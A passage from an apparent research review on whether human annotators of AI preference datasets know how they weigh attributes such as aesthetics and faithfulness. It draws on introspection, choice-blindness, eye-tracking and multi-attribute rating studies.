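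The detail and confidence of an explanation are therefore weak evidence that it is true. This counts against the HPD v2 team's decision to hire some low-scoring candidates who could explain their choices adequately. But the face experiment does not show that people also invent reasons for choices they actually made. A participant may know why she chose a face but, when shown the wrong one, trust the experimenter and look for reasons in that photograph.

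### Reports that match the choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge than the sceptical work suggests. They ran five studies with 1,144 participants who passed quality checks. Three compared people's reports of their own weights with their choices, and two tested how well outsiders could judge those people's weights.

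In two of the studies, participants made 100 choices between hypothetical homes to rent. Each trial showed two homes in a table with nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. A third study used real films, with attributes such as the quality of the plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer for one film they had picked. All participants were told to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it.

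Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale, ticked the attributes they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. They also said which direction they preferred on each attribute. The questions were about the 100 choices participants had just made, so it was clear that they should report what had mattered in that batch rather than what matters to them in general.

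Morris and colleagues fitted six models to each person's choices. The basic model is the usual weighted sum with a Bradley–Terry curve, but with each attribute scaled from 0 to 1 over its range and a separate parameter for how consistently the person follows her own values. The other five models cover common shortcuts. A person may decide based on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or consider only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. The last two models combine the third shortcut with each of the first two.

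The researchers then calculated how probable each model was given the person's choices, a calculation that penalizes flexible models, and averaged the fitted weights in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose a model in which only size counts, with a weight of 1, has a probability of 0.7, and a weighted sum with weights of 0.8 on size and 0.4 on the kitchen has a probability of 0.3. The averaged weights are then 0.94 for size and 0.12 for the kitchen. Morris and colleagues averaged the three kinds of self-report in the same way, so that reported and fitted weights were in the same format.

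Each participant's score is the correlation between her nine reported weights and her nine fitted ones. A score of 1 means the two sets rise and fall in exact proportion. A participant who clearly used only one attribute scores 1 if she reports using only that one, and about −0.13 if she reports using only a different one.

| Choices | People analysed | Average correlation | Leaving out people who used one attribute | Observers' average correlation |
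|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

About half of the participants choosing homes and 15% of those choosing films used only one attribute. Leaving them out lowers the average correlations only slightly. Participants might have scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so Morris and colleagues repeated the calculation with only each person's three highest-weighted attributes. The averages were then 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. These figures are probably the closer comparison, because annotation guidelines usually name only a few attributes, all of which are supposed to matter. However, a correlation over three numbers is very noisy for any one person.

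The observers' scores bear on Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people apply general theories when they explain their own choices. Morris and colleagues paired each observer with one earlier participant, showed the observer all of that person's choices and offered a bonus for accurately reporting the person's weights. Observers could use the choices and any common theory about homes or films, but they had no access to the other person's thoughts. They did fairly well on homes, so a participant could have worked out much of her own weighting from her choices alone. Participants were still clearly more accurate than observers, although they were offered no bonus for accuracy.

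Morris and colleagues think introspection plausibly explains the gap. They acknowledge that participants may also have known facts about themselves that no observer could know, such as an old dislike of small homes. If such knowledge explained the gap, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have reported their weights more accurately, and observers who resembled their participant in age or background should have guessed better, but neither happened.

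These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The average guess was 0.44. Three guessed 0.80 and none guessed higher.

Part of the disagreement with older research may come from how the older studies fitted the weights. Morris and colleagues argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s, including Slovic and Lichtenstein's, wrongly assumed that everybody uses a weighted sum of all the attributes. Only 40% of Morris and colleagues' own participants did. If an analyst fits a weighted sum to the choices of someone who decides on a single attribute, the fitted weights may be wrong, making that person's accurate report look mistaken.

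People were worse at reporting their method than their weights. Between 35% and 47% picked out the method that best fitted their choices, when guessing would give about 17%. An annotator may therefore be able to say that aesthetics mattered more to her than faithfulness without knowing whether she traded one against the other or, as the HPD v2 guidelines require, used faithfulness only to break ties. People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. No trait the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had, so a dataset builder could not find the accurate reporters by asking annotators how well they know themselves.

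### When nobody lists the attributes

An annotator comparing two images has to find the differences before she can weigh them, whereas a table names and measures every attribute for the chooser. Morris and colleagues call this a key limitation of their work, and think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't presented explicitly. The lower scores for films may be a sign of this problem, since cinematography is closer to aesthetics than floor area is. But the film participants also read a table, and fewer of them relied on a single attribute, so the lower scores could have other causes.

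The annotator who hates malformed hands but seldom notices them would seem to exaggerate even if she reported her values accurately. She may also fail to notice what is going on in her own mind. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people often miss their own mental processes because their attention is elsewhere, just as viewers absorbed in a task miss a gorilla walking through the scene. If he is right, annotators could report their weights better by attending to how they choose, though he describes the existing evidence as mostly indirect. The participants who chose homes and films were told to watch how they chose, which may have made them more accurate than an ordinary annotator would be.

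The format may also change the weights themselves. Hayes and Trueblood cite research in which the other options on offer influenced people's choices differently depending on whether attributes were shown as numbers or pictures. A person's weights estimated from a table could then differ from those she uses when looking at pictures, even if she reports both correctly.

### Swapped answers in text annotation

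Wu adapted the face experiment to the annotation of AI output, using text instead of images. Fifty people recruited online saw 20 pairs of AI-written answers each, taken from a public dataset, and picked the better answer in every pair. In half of the trials, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed one answer under a heading saying they had selected it. In four of these trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

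Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%. Since 39 of the 50 participants never objected, all 18 objections came from 11 people. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of swaps that people missed, but this treats the 200 trials as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

| What the person wrote after a swap | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
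| The answer shown was not the one they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Vague praise that would fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models sorted the justifications, with manual checks. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how people came to associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The page then showed the rival answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

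Raters could trace 111 of the justifications to a particular answer. Of these, 42 drew on the rejected answer, so they cannot be why the person chose the other one. The other 62% fit the answer the person had actually picked. Many people seem to have remembered some of their reasons but did not notice that the text on the page was the wrong one.

Someone who misses a swap either did not recognise that the text was the wrong one or did not say so. She did not necessarily choose at random, and her weights may still be stable. An annotator who always counts accuracy twice as much as style would choose consistently, but could still fail to tell a moment later which of two unfamiliar paragraphs she had picked. Wu did not measure attributes or fit weights, and leaves testing whether people would repeat their choices to future work. The original choices are still usable as labels, since ordinary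 annotation software does not swap anything.

Wu still takes the result as a sign that preference labels may be unstable, and notes that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. This agreement rate is better evidence for the claim than the missed swaps. It suggests that many preferences were weak, which would also make swaps easier to miss.

The experiment is evidence against treating the reasons people give after a choice as a record of what caused it. The problem may be no smaller for images, since people missed swapped faces about as often as swapped text. Wu also cites research in which a swap changed people's later choices between faces, so asking people to justify their choices could alter the preferences they are meant to explain.

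### Stated priorities in the PRISM data

Chen and colleagues made a larger comparison of stated priorities with behaviour, also for text, using PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models collected in late 2023. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important attributes of an AI's answers were to them, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. In each conversation, up to four models then answered the same opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The comparison covers 29,347 of these answers, from conversations with 1,396 people, and uses the seven attributes that participants also rated after each conversation.

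They tested whether people who say an attribute matters more also reward it more. In their model, the weight that person i gives attribute k is

β_k + γ_k × S_ik

where β_k is the average weight and S_ik is how important she rated the attribute compared with the other six. A positive γ means that stated and captured weights match, at least in direction.

Chen and colleagues first measured the attributes with simple text features, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for factuality and the number of cautionary phrases for safety. The average γ was 0.09 rating points with a standard error of 0.08, so they detected no match.

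They got a different result when they measured attributes by other people's perceptions. They scored each answer on an attribute using the average rating that other participants had given the model that produced it. In an analysis with both kinds of measure, the average γ was 0.85 for perceived attributes and 0.00 for text features. The match was also specific to the attribute, since perceptions alone gave an average γ of 0.93, which fell to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute.

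Poor measurement probably explains part of the failure with text features. The feature meant to capture factuality had almost no association with how factual people found the answers. The perception measure also has weaknesses, because it averages over many people and describes a model's typical answers rather than the particular answer someone scored. Chen and colleagues planned the test with text features in advance, but they added the comparison between measures later and call it exploratory.

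The survey did not ask about length, although length had the largest weight of the 12 text features. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. People's relative priorities among the seven named attributes did not predict their weight on length, but their written requests did. For each person, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of other conversations with requests for shorter answers minus the share with requests for longer ones. An increase from 0 to 1 in this difference was associated with a 6.16-point drop in the weight on length, about enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers.

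Few people are at that extreme, and a typical difference between participants (one standard deviation) changed the weight by only 0.78 points. The link also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Their program missed most requests, especially indirect ones, so the true relationship could be stronger or weaker.

Similar problems could arise with images. Someone who says that aesthetics matters most to her may not favour saturated colours, simply because saturation is a poor measure of what she finds beautiful. Other people's ratings of each image's beauty would test her statement more fairly. If a researcher wants to know how she weighs a concrete property, such as saturation, a request she has made about it may be more informative than her rating of how much aesthetics matters.

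After each conversation, participants also said how much each attribute had led them to choose their top-rated answer. These reasons were strongly associated with how well they thought the answer did on the same attribute (0.55, standardised) and barely associated with the matching text feature (0.03). People may well know which impressions guided them. But participants reported their reasons and impressions together, after the conversation, so the agreement may partly reflect similar wording or an attempt to be consistent.

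PRISM is much weaker evidence about individuals than the experiments with homes and films, because its participants had a median of only six conversations, compared with 100 choices in those experiments. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they valued length. But when they estimated each person's weights from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Their simulations produced similarly low correlations even when stable differences existed. Stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions of which answers a person would prefer, but because the weights are so hard to estimate, this is not good evidence that people misreport them.

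### Rating one at a time and choosing between two

PRISM participants scored every answer, but a pairwise label records a choice, and people may weigh attributes differently in the two tasks. *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions* (Lee and Hare, 2021) analysed six datasets in which people evaluated snack foods and chose between pairs of them. Models that kept each attribute's importance the same in both tasks failed to reproduce basic patterns in the choices, and predicted choices, response times and confidence less well than models that let importance change.

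The journal version, *Evidence accumulates for individual attributes during value-based decisions* (2023), compares models that use separate attributes with models that use only an overall value for each snack. People's choices were affected by how much two snacks differed in their mix of attributes, and only the models with separate attributes could reproduce this effect. This is some reason for caution about reward models, which reduce each image to one score. However, the overall values for snacks came from people's ratings, while a reward model learns its scores from the choices themselves.

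Choosing can also change how people rate an option's attributes. In five experiments, Lee and Holyoak (2021, *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*) had people repeatedly rate the pleasure and nutrition of snacks, and found that the ratings shifted when people had to choose between two snacks. *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making* reports that after a choice, people raised the chosen snack's pleasure rating more than its nutrition rating.

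The order and form of the questions may therefore affect the weights in an image dataset. ImageRewardDB requires rankings to match earlier scores, which could carry the weights annotators use for single images into the pairwise labels, whereas Pick-a-Pic's users only compare images side by side. The same person's labels could have different captured weights under the two procedures, even if she said both times that the same things mattered to her.

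## Eye-tracking and attention experiments

When an annotator picks an image with a malformed hand, the label doesn't show whether she didn't mind the hand or never looked at it. An eye tracker, which records where a person looks, could in principle distinguish the two cases. Researchers have used one on pairs of generated images, but they analysed only which image people looked at, not which part of it. The evidence on parts of images comes from older work on photographs damaged by compression.

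### Gaze during choices between generated images

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people at Columbia University. Each of the 1,800 trials (60 per person) showed a prompt and two generated images side by side. Participants chose one with an arrow key, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They had no time limit, took 11 seconds on average, and received no criteria for choosing, much like users of Pick-a-Pic.

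All 150 pairs in the pool were photorealistic. The researchers took 100 from two public preference datasets, leaving out pairs with severe artefacts, and made the other 50 themselves from long prompts, keeping the two best outputs for each. Participants therefore mostly compared good images with subtle differences, so the study provides little evidence about how people react to obvious defects.

For most of a trial, participants divided their viewing time evenly between the images. About one second before the key press, their gaze began to shift towards the image they would choose, and by the key press they were looking at it about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade. Shimojo and colleagues described it in 2003, and *The Tell-Tale Look* reports that in early studies it began about 1.6 seconds before the choice.

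Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict choices and confidence from gaze, and tested them only on participants left out of the training. A fixation here is an eye pause of at least a tenth of a second.

| Information the classifier used | What it predicted | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the last fixation | Left or right image | 76% | 50% |
| All gaze measures | Left or right image | 75.1% | 50% |
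| All gaze measures except the last location | Left or right image | 67.6% | 50% |
| Number of switches between the images | High confidence or not | 66.1% | 55% |
| All gaze measures | High confidence or not | 62.4% | 55% |
| Response time | High confidence or not | 58.1% | 55% |

Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 67.6% as a sign that participants look more at the chosen image throughout the trial. They dropped the location of the last fixation from the predictors but don't report removing the final second from the totals for viewing time and number of fixations, which weakens the evidence. On average, participants looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80% over the last second, that second alone can give it an advantage of up to 0.30 seconds, so the cascade could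 account for the whole difference. The first fixation did not predict the choice.

Participants switched between the images 0.38 times per second in low-confidence trials and 0.31 times per second in high-confidence ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using this signal to reduce the influence of uncertain labels on a reward model, or to filter them out. That might make the labels cleaner, but people may also look back and forth because they find one image more beautiful and the other more faithful. Filtering could therefore discard the pairs that best show how people trade one attribute against the other. The agreement threshold in HPSv3 probably discards such pairs too.

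The study's main limitation for the question of attributes is that the software recorded only whether each fixation fell on the left image, the right image or the prompt. A look at a malformed hand counted the same as a look at the sky behind it. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether people look at artefacts or at regions that match the prompt. They counted gaze shifts between each image and the prompt, which is the closest they came to measuring whether people check faithfulness, but did not compare those counts with how well the images followed the prompt.

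### The attentional drift-diffusion model

People could look longer at the image they choose because looking makes it more attractive, or because they have already begun to prefer it. The attentional drift-diffusion model (Krajbich and colleagues, 2010) is a mathematical version of the first explanation. It describes a choice as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence, in which an option counts for less while the person looks at the other one.

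Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, set out the steps for a choice between two snacks. The person has already rated each snack, and these ratings are the values r_left and r_right. A running total x starts at zero and changes every millisecond. While she looks at the left snack,

x_t = x_{t−1} + d(r_left − θ r_right) + ε_t

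and while she looks at the right one,

x_t = x_{t−1} + d(θ r_left − r_right) + ε_t

She chooses the left snack if x reaches +1 first and the right snack if it reaches −1 first. The number d sets how fast evidence accumulates, and ε_t is random noise. The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a snack's value that counts while she is looking away from it. With θ = 1, gaze has no effect. Krajbich and colleagues' best fit to their data had θ = 0.3, d = 0.0002 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

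Suppose the left option has a rating of 4 and the right one a rating of 5. While she looks left, x rises on average by 0.0002 × (4 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.0005 per millisecond. While she looks right, it changes by 0.0002 × (0.3 × 4 − 5) = −0.00076. The outcome then depends on how she divides her time:

| Share of viewing time on the left option | Average change in x per second | Chance of choosing left |
|---|---|---|
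| 50% | −0.13 | 34% |
| 60% | about 0 | 50% |
| 70% | +0.12 | 65% |

The last column treats the average change as constant and uses the standard formula for this kind of process, in which v is the average change per millisecond and σ is the standard deviation of the noise:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v/σ²))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. If gaze has no effect (θ = 1), these parameters make a one-point difference in ratings equal to one logit, so the option rated 5 wins 73.1% of the time. With θ = 0.3 and equal viewing time, it wins about 66%. Reward models have no term for gaze, so if looking affects choices, its effect will become part of the images' scores. An image with a bright patch that attracts the eye would then get a higher score even if nobody valued the patch.

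The basic model discounts whole options, not separate attributes. Zylberberg and colleagues mention extensions to separate attributes, in which an annotator could discount anatomy while thinking about colour. *Choice-induced preference change may be the result of fluctuating attention to attributes* reports results that give this idea some support. They suggest that an attribute's influence can differ between the early and late parts of a decision.

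### Does looking change the choice?

According to *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*, Shimojo and colleagues proposed a feedback loop in which people look more at what they like and come to like what they look at. Testing whether looking increases liking requires controlling how long people look. Shimojo and colleagues (2003) and Armel and colleagues (2008) did this, and their participants tended to choose the option they saw for longer. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Attention biases preferential choice by enhancing an option's value*, found that directing attention affected preferences more than it affected a comparable perceptual judgement, which suggests that attention does more than help people see an option clearly.

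These experiments are good evidence that looking can influence a choice, but the influence seems to be small. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bhatnagar and Orquin (2022) in which such manipulations typically moved choice probabilities by about 2–4% from a baseline of 50%. In the example above, raising the left option's share of viewing time from 50% to 60% raises its chance of being chosen by about 15 percentage points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the experiments did not all change viewing time by that amount. But Zylberberg and colleagues also see a conflict between the small experimental effects and a model that discounts by 70% the value of whatever a person isn't looking at.

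They tested two other predictions of the model on data from six published studies of snack choices. Because the discount is proportional, looking away from an option lowers its value more when that value is high. An option valued at 5 loses 3.5, and one valued at 1 loses 0.7. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when people like both snacks. In the four datasets that allowed this test, the link between last look and choice either did not change significantly or became weaker.

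The other prediction is that the chosen snack has a larger lead in viewing time when people choose the snack they had rated lower than when they choose in line with their ratings. If gaze affects choices as the model assumes, it probably helped the lower-rated snack in those trials. Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference in this lead between the two kinds of trials in any dataset.

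They then built a model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. The person decides when the running total reaches a bound, and her eyes move to the chosen option about 0.35 seconds later on average. Pressing the key usually takes longer, so she is probably already looking at her choice when she presses it. Each shift of gaze is abrupt, but the timing varies, so average gaze towards the chosen option rises gradually over many trials, like a cascade. They fitted the model to choices and response times without using the gaze data, but chose the eye-movement delay to match the size of the observed gaze effects. Participants' gaze also continued to move towards the chosen snack in the 200 milliseconds after the key press, which supports their account because looking could no longer affect the choice.

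*Two systems drive attention to rewards* (Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues, 2014) found this shift in gaze towards the selected item both when participants chose an item to keep and when they chose one to discard. Where people look just before choosing is therefore better evidence of what they are about to select than of what they like.

However, post-decision gaze does not explain all the results. Viewing time predicted choices more strongly in the data than in Zylberberg and colleagues' model. In trials with only two or three looks, people were also more likely to choose the option they saw first if they looked at it for a long time on that first look, which the model does not predict. A model that combined both explanations also failed to fit some of the results. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze before the key press probably reflects both the decision and what follows it.

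People may also differ in how much looking affects their choices. When Zylberberg and colleagues fitted the original model to 39 people separately, θ was 0 for five of them, meaning a snack lost all its value when they looked away, and 1 for two others, meaning gaze had no effect. Some of this spread is probably noise, since each person made only about 100 choices. The fits also depend on the original model, which Zylberberg and colleagues question in the same paper.

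The Columbia results are compatible with post-decision gaze. The shift began only about a second before the key press in trials averaging 11 seconds, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in the cascade between confidence levels. If the eyes move after the decision, its difficulty should have little effect on the cascade. However, the test was not very sensitive, because only 24 people gave enough low-confidence answers to be included. The last fixation's 76% accuracy may mostly come from detecting decisions already made, in which case it contains little information about what led to them.

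### Attention to parts of an image

The best evidence on image regions comes from experiments at Delft University of Technology, which Alers describes in *Image Quality Experience* (2015). The researchers saved 40 photographs, each with an obvious subject such as a face or an animal, at four levels of JPEG compression. Twenty people rated the quality of all 160 versions. Another 40 people looked at versions of the photographs as if browsing an album, and the researchers used their gaze to define each photograph's region of interest, the part that attracts most attention when people have no task.

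The researchers then selected 20 photographs whose region of interest covered 10–16% of the picture. For each one, they took a better and a worse version and exchanged the regions of interest, producing one image with a clear face on a damaged background and another with a damaged face on a clear background. Fifteen new participants rated 80 of these composites. If people simply averaged quality over the picture, each part would count in proportion to its area. Alers instead fitted

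rating = w₁ × (region's share of the area) × (region's quality) + w₂ × ×

where the quality of each part is the earlier participants' rating of the version it came from. The weights were 3.80 for the region of interest and 0.65 for the background, when simple averaging would make both equal to 1.

The thesis abstract summarises this as the region of interest having a five times stronger effect than the rest of the image, but that ratio applies to equal areas. If the region covers 13% of the picture, its total influence is 3.80 × 0.13 = 0.49, and the background's is 0.65 × 0.87 = 0.57. Lowering the region's quality by 20 points would then take about 10 points off the overall rating, compared with about 11 for the same drop across the background. A region of this size therefore matters about as much as the rest of the image. Very poor backgrounds had more influence than this, and a good region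 of interest then helped less.

*Image Saliency, Visual Attention and Image Quality* (2010) describes a similar pattern for colour, in which people may not notice a moderate shift on a wall, but a much smaller one on a face strongly affects how they judge the picture.

Damage in a region that attracts attention therefore lowers quality ratings more than similar damage over an equal area elsewhere, but this doesn't show that attention is the reason. The Delft researchers changed where the damage was without directing participants' gaze, and people often look at faces and animals, which they may also care about more. A blocky face might lower a rating because people look at it longer or because they mind blockiness more in a face than in grass. The participants also rated one image at a time, so the weights may not carry over to choices between two images.

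The task changes where people look. Alers compared people who viewed images freely with people who scored their quality. When an image had a clear subject, those scoring it spent a larger share of their time looking outside the subject, probably to search for damage. The difference was less clear in images without an obvious subject. *Task impact on the visual attention in subjective image quality assessment* also reports that how people view images depends on the task.

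It is less certain whether defects themselves attract attention. Alers found that loss of quality did not consistently change where people looked, but according to *Interactions of visual attention and quality perception*, distortions can draw attention away from where it would normally go. The effect may depend on the defect, since JPEG compression spreads blocks and blur over a whole picture, while a sixth finger is a local error unrelated to blur.

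Instructions could therefore change how often annotators find a defect without changing how much they mind it. ImageRewardDB's annotators score fidelity first, so they may inspect the background more thoroughly than Pick-a-Pic's users, which would give fidelity a larger captured weight in their labels.

Some attributes may also depend on direct gaze more than others. In *Studying the Effect of Optimizing the Image Quality in Saliency Regions*, Alers, Liu and colleagues note that people see fine detail poorly at the edge of their vision but can judge brightness across the whole field of view, so they expect that changing brightness or contrast instead of compression could give very different results. An annotator might take in a generated image's lighting at a glance but miss a malformed hand unless she looked straight at it. If so, hurried viewing would reduce the weight of fidelity in the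 labels more than that of aesthetics. This is plausible but untested for preference labels.

Engineers have tried to improve automatic measures of image quality by giving more weight to damage where people look, because an artefact is probably more annoying in a region that attracts attention (*Does where you Gaze on an Image Affect your Perception of Quality?*). *Interactions of visual attention and quality perception* describes the results as contradictory. *How Does Image Content Affect the Added Value of Visual Attention* offers a partial explanation: viewers agree on where to look much more in some pictures than in others, and that variation predicts how much gaze data helps. An average map of attention may therefore be a poor guide to what one annotator saw in a cluttered scene.

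Apparently no one has published an experiment that records or directs annotators' gaze on pairs of generated images and tests whether a defect changes their choices more where they look than the same defect does elsewhere. In some datasets, annotators marked defective regions on request, but the marks don't show that they looked at those regions when choosing. The experiment outlined earlier, which draws annotators' attention to a malformed hand in a random half of trials, could do this by flashing a cue where the hand will be just before the images appear.

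Recording gaze in the same trials would help check that the cue worked. The tracker at Columbia had an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. In a large picture, that is precise enough to tell whether an annotator looked at a hand or a face, but not whether they looked at the fifth finger or the sixth. A fixation on the hand also would not prove that the annotator had counted the fingers.

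## Datasets that record attribute judgements beside the overall choice

In several datasets, people compare two generated images overall and on named attributes, so an analyst can check which attribute judgements go with the overall one. Eye tracking can't show whether an annotator counted the fingers on a hand, but a researcher can ask her which image has the better hands. The analyst still has to estimate any weights with a statistical model or, more often, from simple correlations.

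### Six attributes and an overall rating

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images on six attributes and overall. They answered each question on a five-point scale, from one image being significantly better to the other being significantly better, or marked it "not relevant".

| Attribute | What the raters compared |
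|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Which image looks better |
| Composition | Whether the locations and numbers of things match the prompt |
| Style | Details of style and colour |
| Artefacts | Stray sparkles and unrendered patches, but not deformed objects |
| Anatomy | Whether bodies and objects have the right shape, with no missing parts |
| Object adherence | Whether the objects named in the prompt are there |

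The images came from 14 open-weight generators according to the main text, though the appendix lists 15. Each rater judged about 30 pairs, for a total of roughly 1,200 comparisons.

Only one person rated each pair, so the data can't show how often two people agree about the same images. Parthasarathy and colleagues instead measured whether raters agreed about each generator, and found above-chance agreement on all seven questions. This is a weaker result, because people can agree that an old generator draws bad hands and still disagree about most individual pairs. The raters' tastes seem fairly ordinary. Their overall ranking of the generators correlated at 0.87 with that of ImgSys, a public voting site, and their ratings on a subset of the pairs correlated at 0.75 to 0.88 with those of college students, depending on the question.

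Overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, and aesthetics had one of the strongest correlations. Composition correlated with object adherence. Aesthetics correlated only weakly with style, as did anatomy with artefacts. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may be relatively unimportant to people.

Another explanation is that the generators seldom differed in object adherence. The invented annotator gives faithfulness twice the weight of aesthetics but sees a difference in faithfulness in only 10% of pairs, so her choices correlate more strongly with aesthetics (0.44) than with faithfulness (0.22). The "not relevant" option may have made the comparison more uneven. Raters often used it for style and artefacts, and if the correlations leave those answers out, the remaining pairs are ones where style or artefacts could matter. Nearly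 every prompt names an object, so object adherence probably kept most of its ties.

Anatomy could also correlate with the overall rating only because the prettier images have better anatomy. A regression on all six attributes would partly correct for this.

### Language models answering the same questions

Parthasarathy and colleagues also asked multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, the same questions. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as for people, aesthetics ratings were related to overall ratings. But Claude's overall ratings were also closely related to its object adherence ratings, and GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were almost unrelated to each other. The researchers conclude that these models do not relate attributes to one another the way people do.

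Part of that difference may come from the procedure. The human raters saw all seven questions on one screen, while each prompt to the language models asked about only one attribute. A person's answer about anatomy could therefore influence their answer about artefacts, which couldn't happen with the models. The models' answers were also noisy, and random errors weaken all the correlations among a rater's answers. GPT-4o's correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.34 for style to 0.50 for object adherence. All the language models in the study date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

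### Why one rater answering every question invites a halo effect

People are often unsure about an attribute even when it is the only thing they are judging. In another test by Parthasarathy and colleagues, a human evaluator correctly classified 78.2% of computer-rendered bodies, half of which had abnormal joints. If the evaluator guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell, they guessed on about 44% of the bodies.

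On a form that also asks for an overall preference, an unsure annotator has an easy way to fill the gap. Suppose she chooses only by aesthetics, and anatomy has nothing to do with beauty in these images. In 60% of pairs she can tell which image has the better anatomy. In the other 40% she can't, and marks the image she already prefers. Her anatomy winner is then also her overall favourite in

0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 = 70% of pairs

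and the two answers correlate at 0.40, although anatomy never affected a choice. Adding her aesthetics rating to the regression removes the false weight only if that rating captures everything she found beautiful.

If a different person answers the anatomy question, her guesses don't depend on the first annotator's favourite, and the correlation in this example falls to zero. A halo effect can still remain, because the second person sees the whole picture and may judge the anatomy more kindly if the picture is beautiful. Preventing that requires images in which a researcher has changed only one attribute.

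Using separate raters also has a drawback. A second person may notice a malformed hand that the chooser missed, so her answer describes the image better than it describes what the chooser saw. Averaging several raters improves the description of the image but does not reduce this problem.

### How often the winner on one attribute loses overall

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of form for the much larger MHP dataset, described in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*. They assembled 918,315 pairs from 607,541 images. Three annotators scored both images in each pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail quality, alignment with the prompt and overall quality. Detail quality covers texture and blur as well as distorted faces, hands and limbs.

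The instructions define the overall score as a combination of the other three aspects and personal preference, so some correlation with those aspects is built in. Zhang and colleagues also disqualified candidates who often disagreed with the majority, and had pairs relabelled when a quality inspector's scores differed a lot from the annotators'. Both steps probably make people's priorities look more alike than they are.

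Attributes conflict in some of these pairs. One prompt asks for Venice's Grand Canal with a boatman rowing two boats. The left image is more beautiful, but the right image follows the prompt better.

The paper gives no figure for how often the image that wins on an attribute loses overall, but its accuracy results imply a minimum for aesthetics. An automatic scorer that predicts only beauty picked the aesthetics winner in 82.85% of test pairs and the overall winner in 62.85%. When the same image wins on both, the scorer is either right about both or wrong about both, so the 20-point gap can come only from pairs with different winners. At least 20% of the test pairs must therefore have different winners.

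| Attribute | Scorer | Picks the attribute winner | Picks the overall winner | Pairs with different winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Aesthetic Score | 82.9% | 62.9% | At least 20.0% |
| Alignment | CLIP score | 82.7% | 63.7% | At least 19.0% |
| Detail quality | PickScore | 69.5% − 12.8 = 56.7% | 69.5% | At least 12.8% |

These minimums assume that every pair has a winner on each question. Ties could account for part of the gaps, depending on how they were counted in the accuracies. The results may also contain a copying error, because two different reward models, HPS and HPSv2, have almost identical accuracies on all four questions. The calculation above doesn't use either model's accuracies.

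If about a fifth of pairs really have different winners on aesthetics and overall, annotators were not just copying their overall preference into the aesthetics row, and the halo effect on this form is far from total. The minimums don't show which attribute the overall choice followed when two attributes conflicted, so an analyst would need to check the individual ratings.

An analyst could also use those ratings to measure the halo effect. Since three people scored every pair, the analyst could correlate one annotator's overall preference with her own detail rating and with another annotator's detail rating. The same-person correlation should be higher, and the difference would combine the halo effect with differences in what people noticed. Zhang and colleagues average the three annotators' scores instead.

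Comparing two versions of their reward model suggests that a single score can lose information about an attribute that the network can detect. The version that gives one score per image and prompt picked the image judged better on detail in only 58.8% of pairs. Adding a component that scores each attribute separately raised this to 85.2%, while accuracy on the overall choice rose only from 74.1% to 74.2%.

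### Asking each question separately

*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) reports more than two million votes that the annotation company Rapidata collected through mobile apps from 144,292 people in 145 countries. The votes compare images from four generators on 282 prompts. In each short session, people answered only one kind of question: which image they preferred, which was more plausible and had fewer odd or impossible-looking things (coherence), or which better reflected the caption. Someone might answer different kinds of questions in different sessions, but never together about the same pair.

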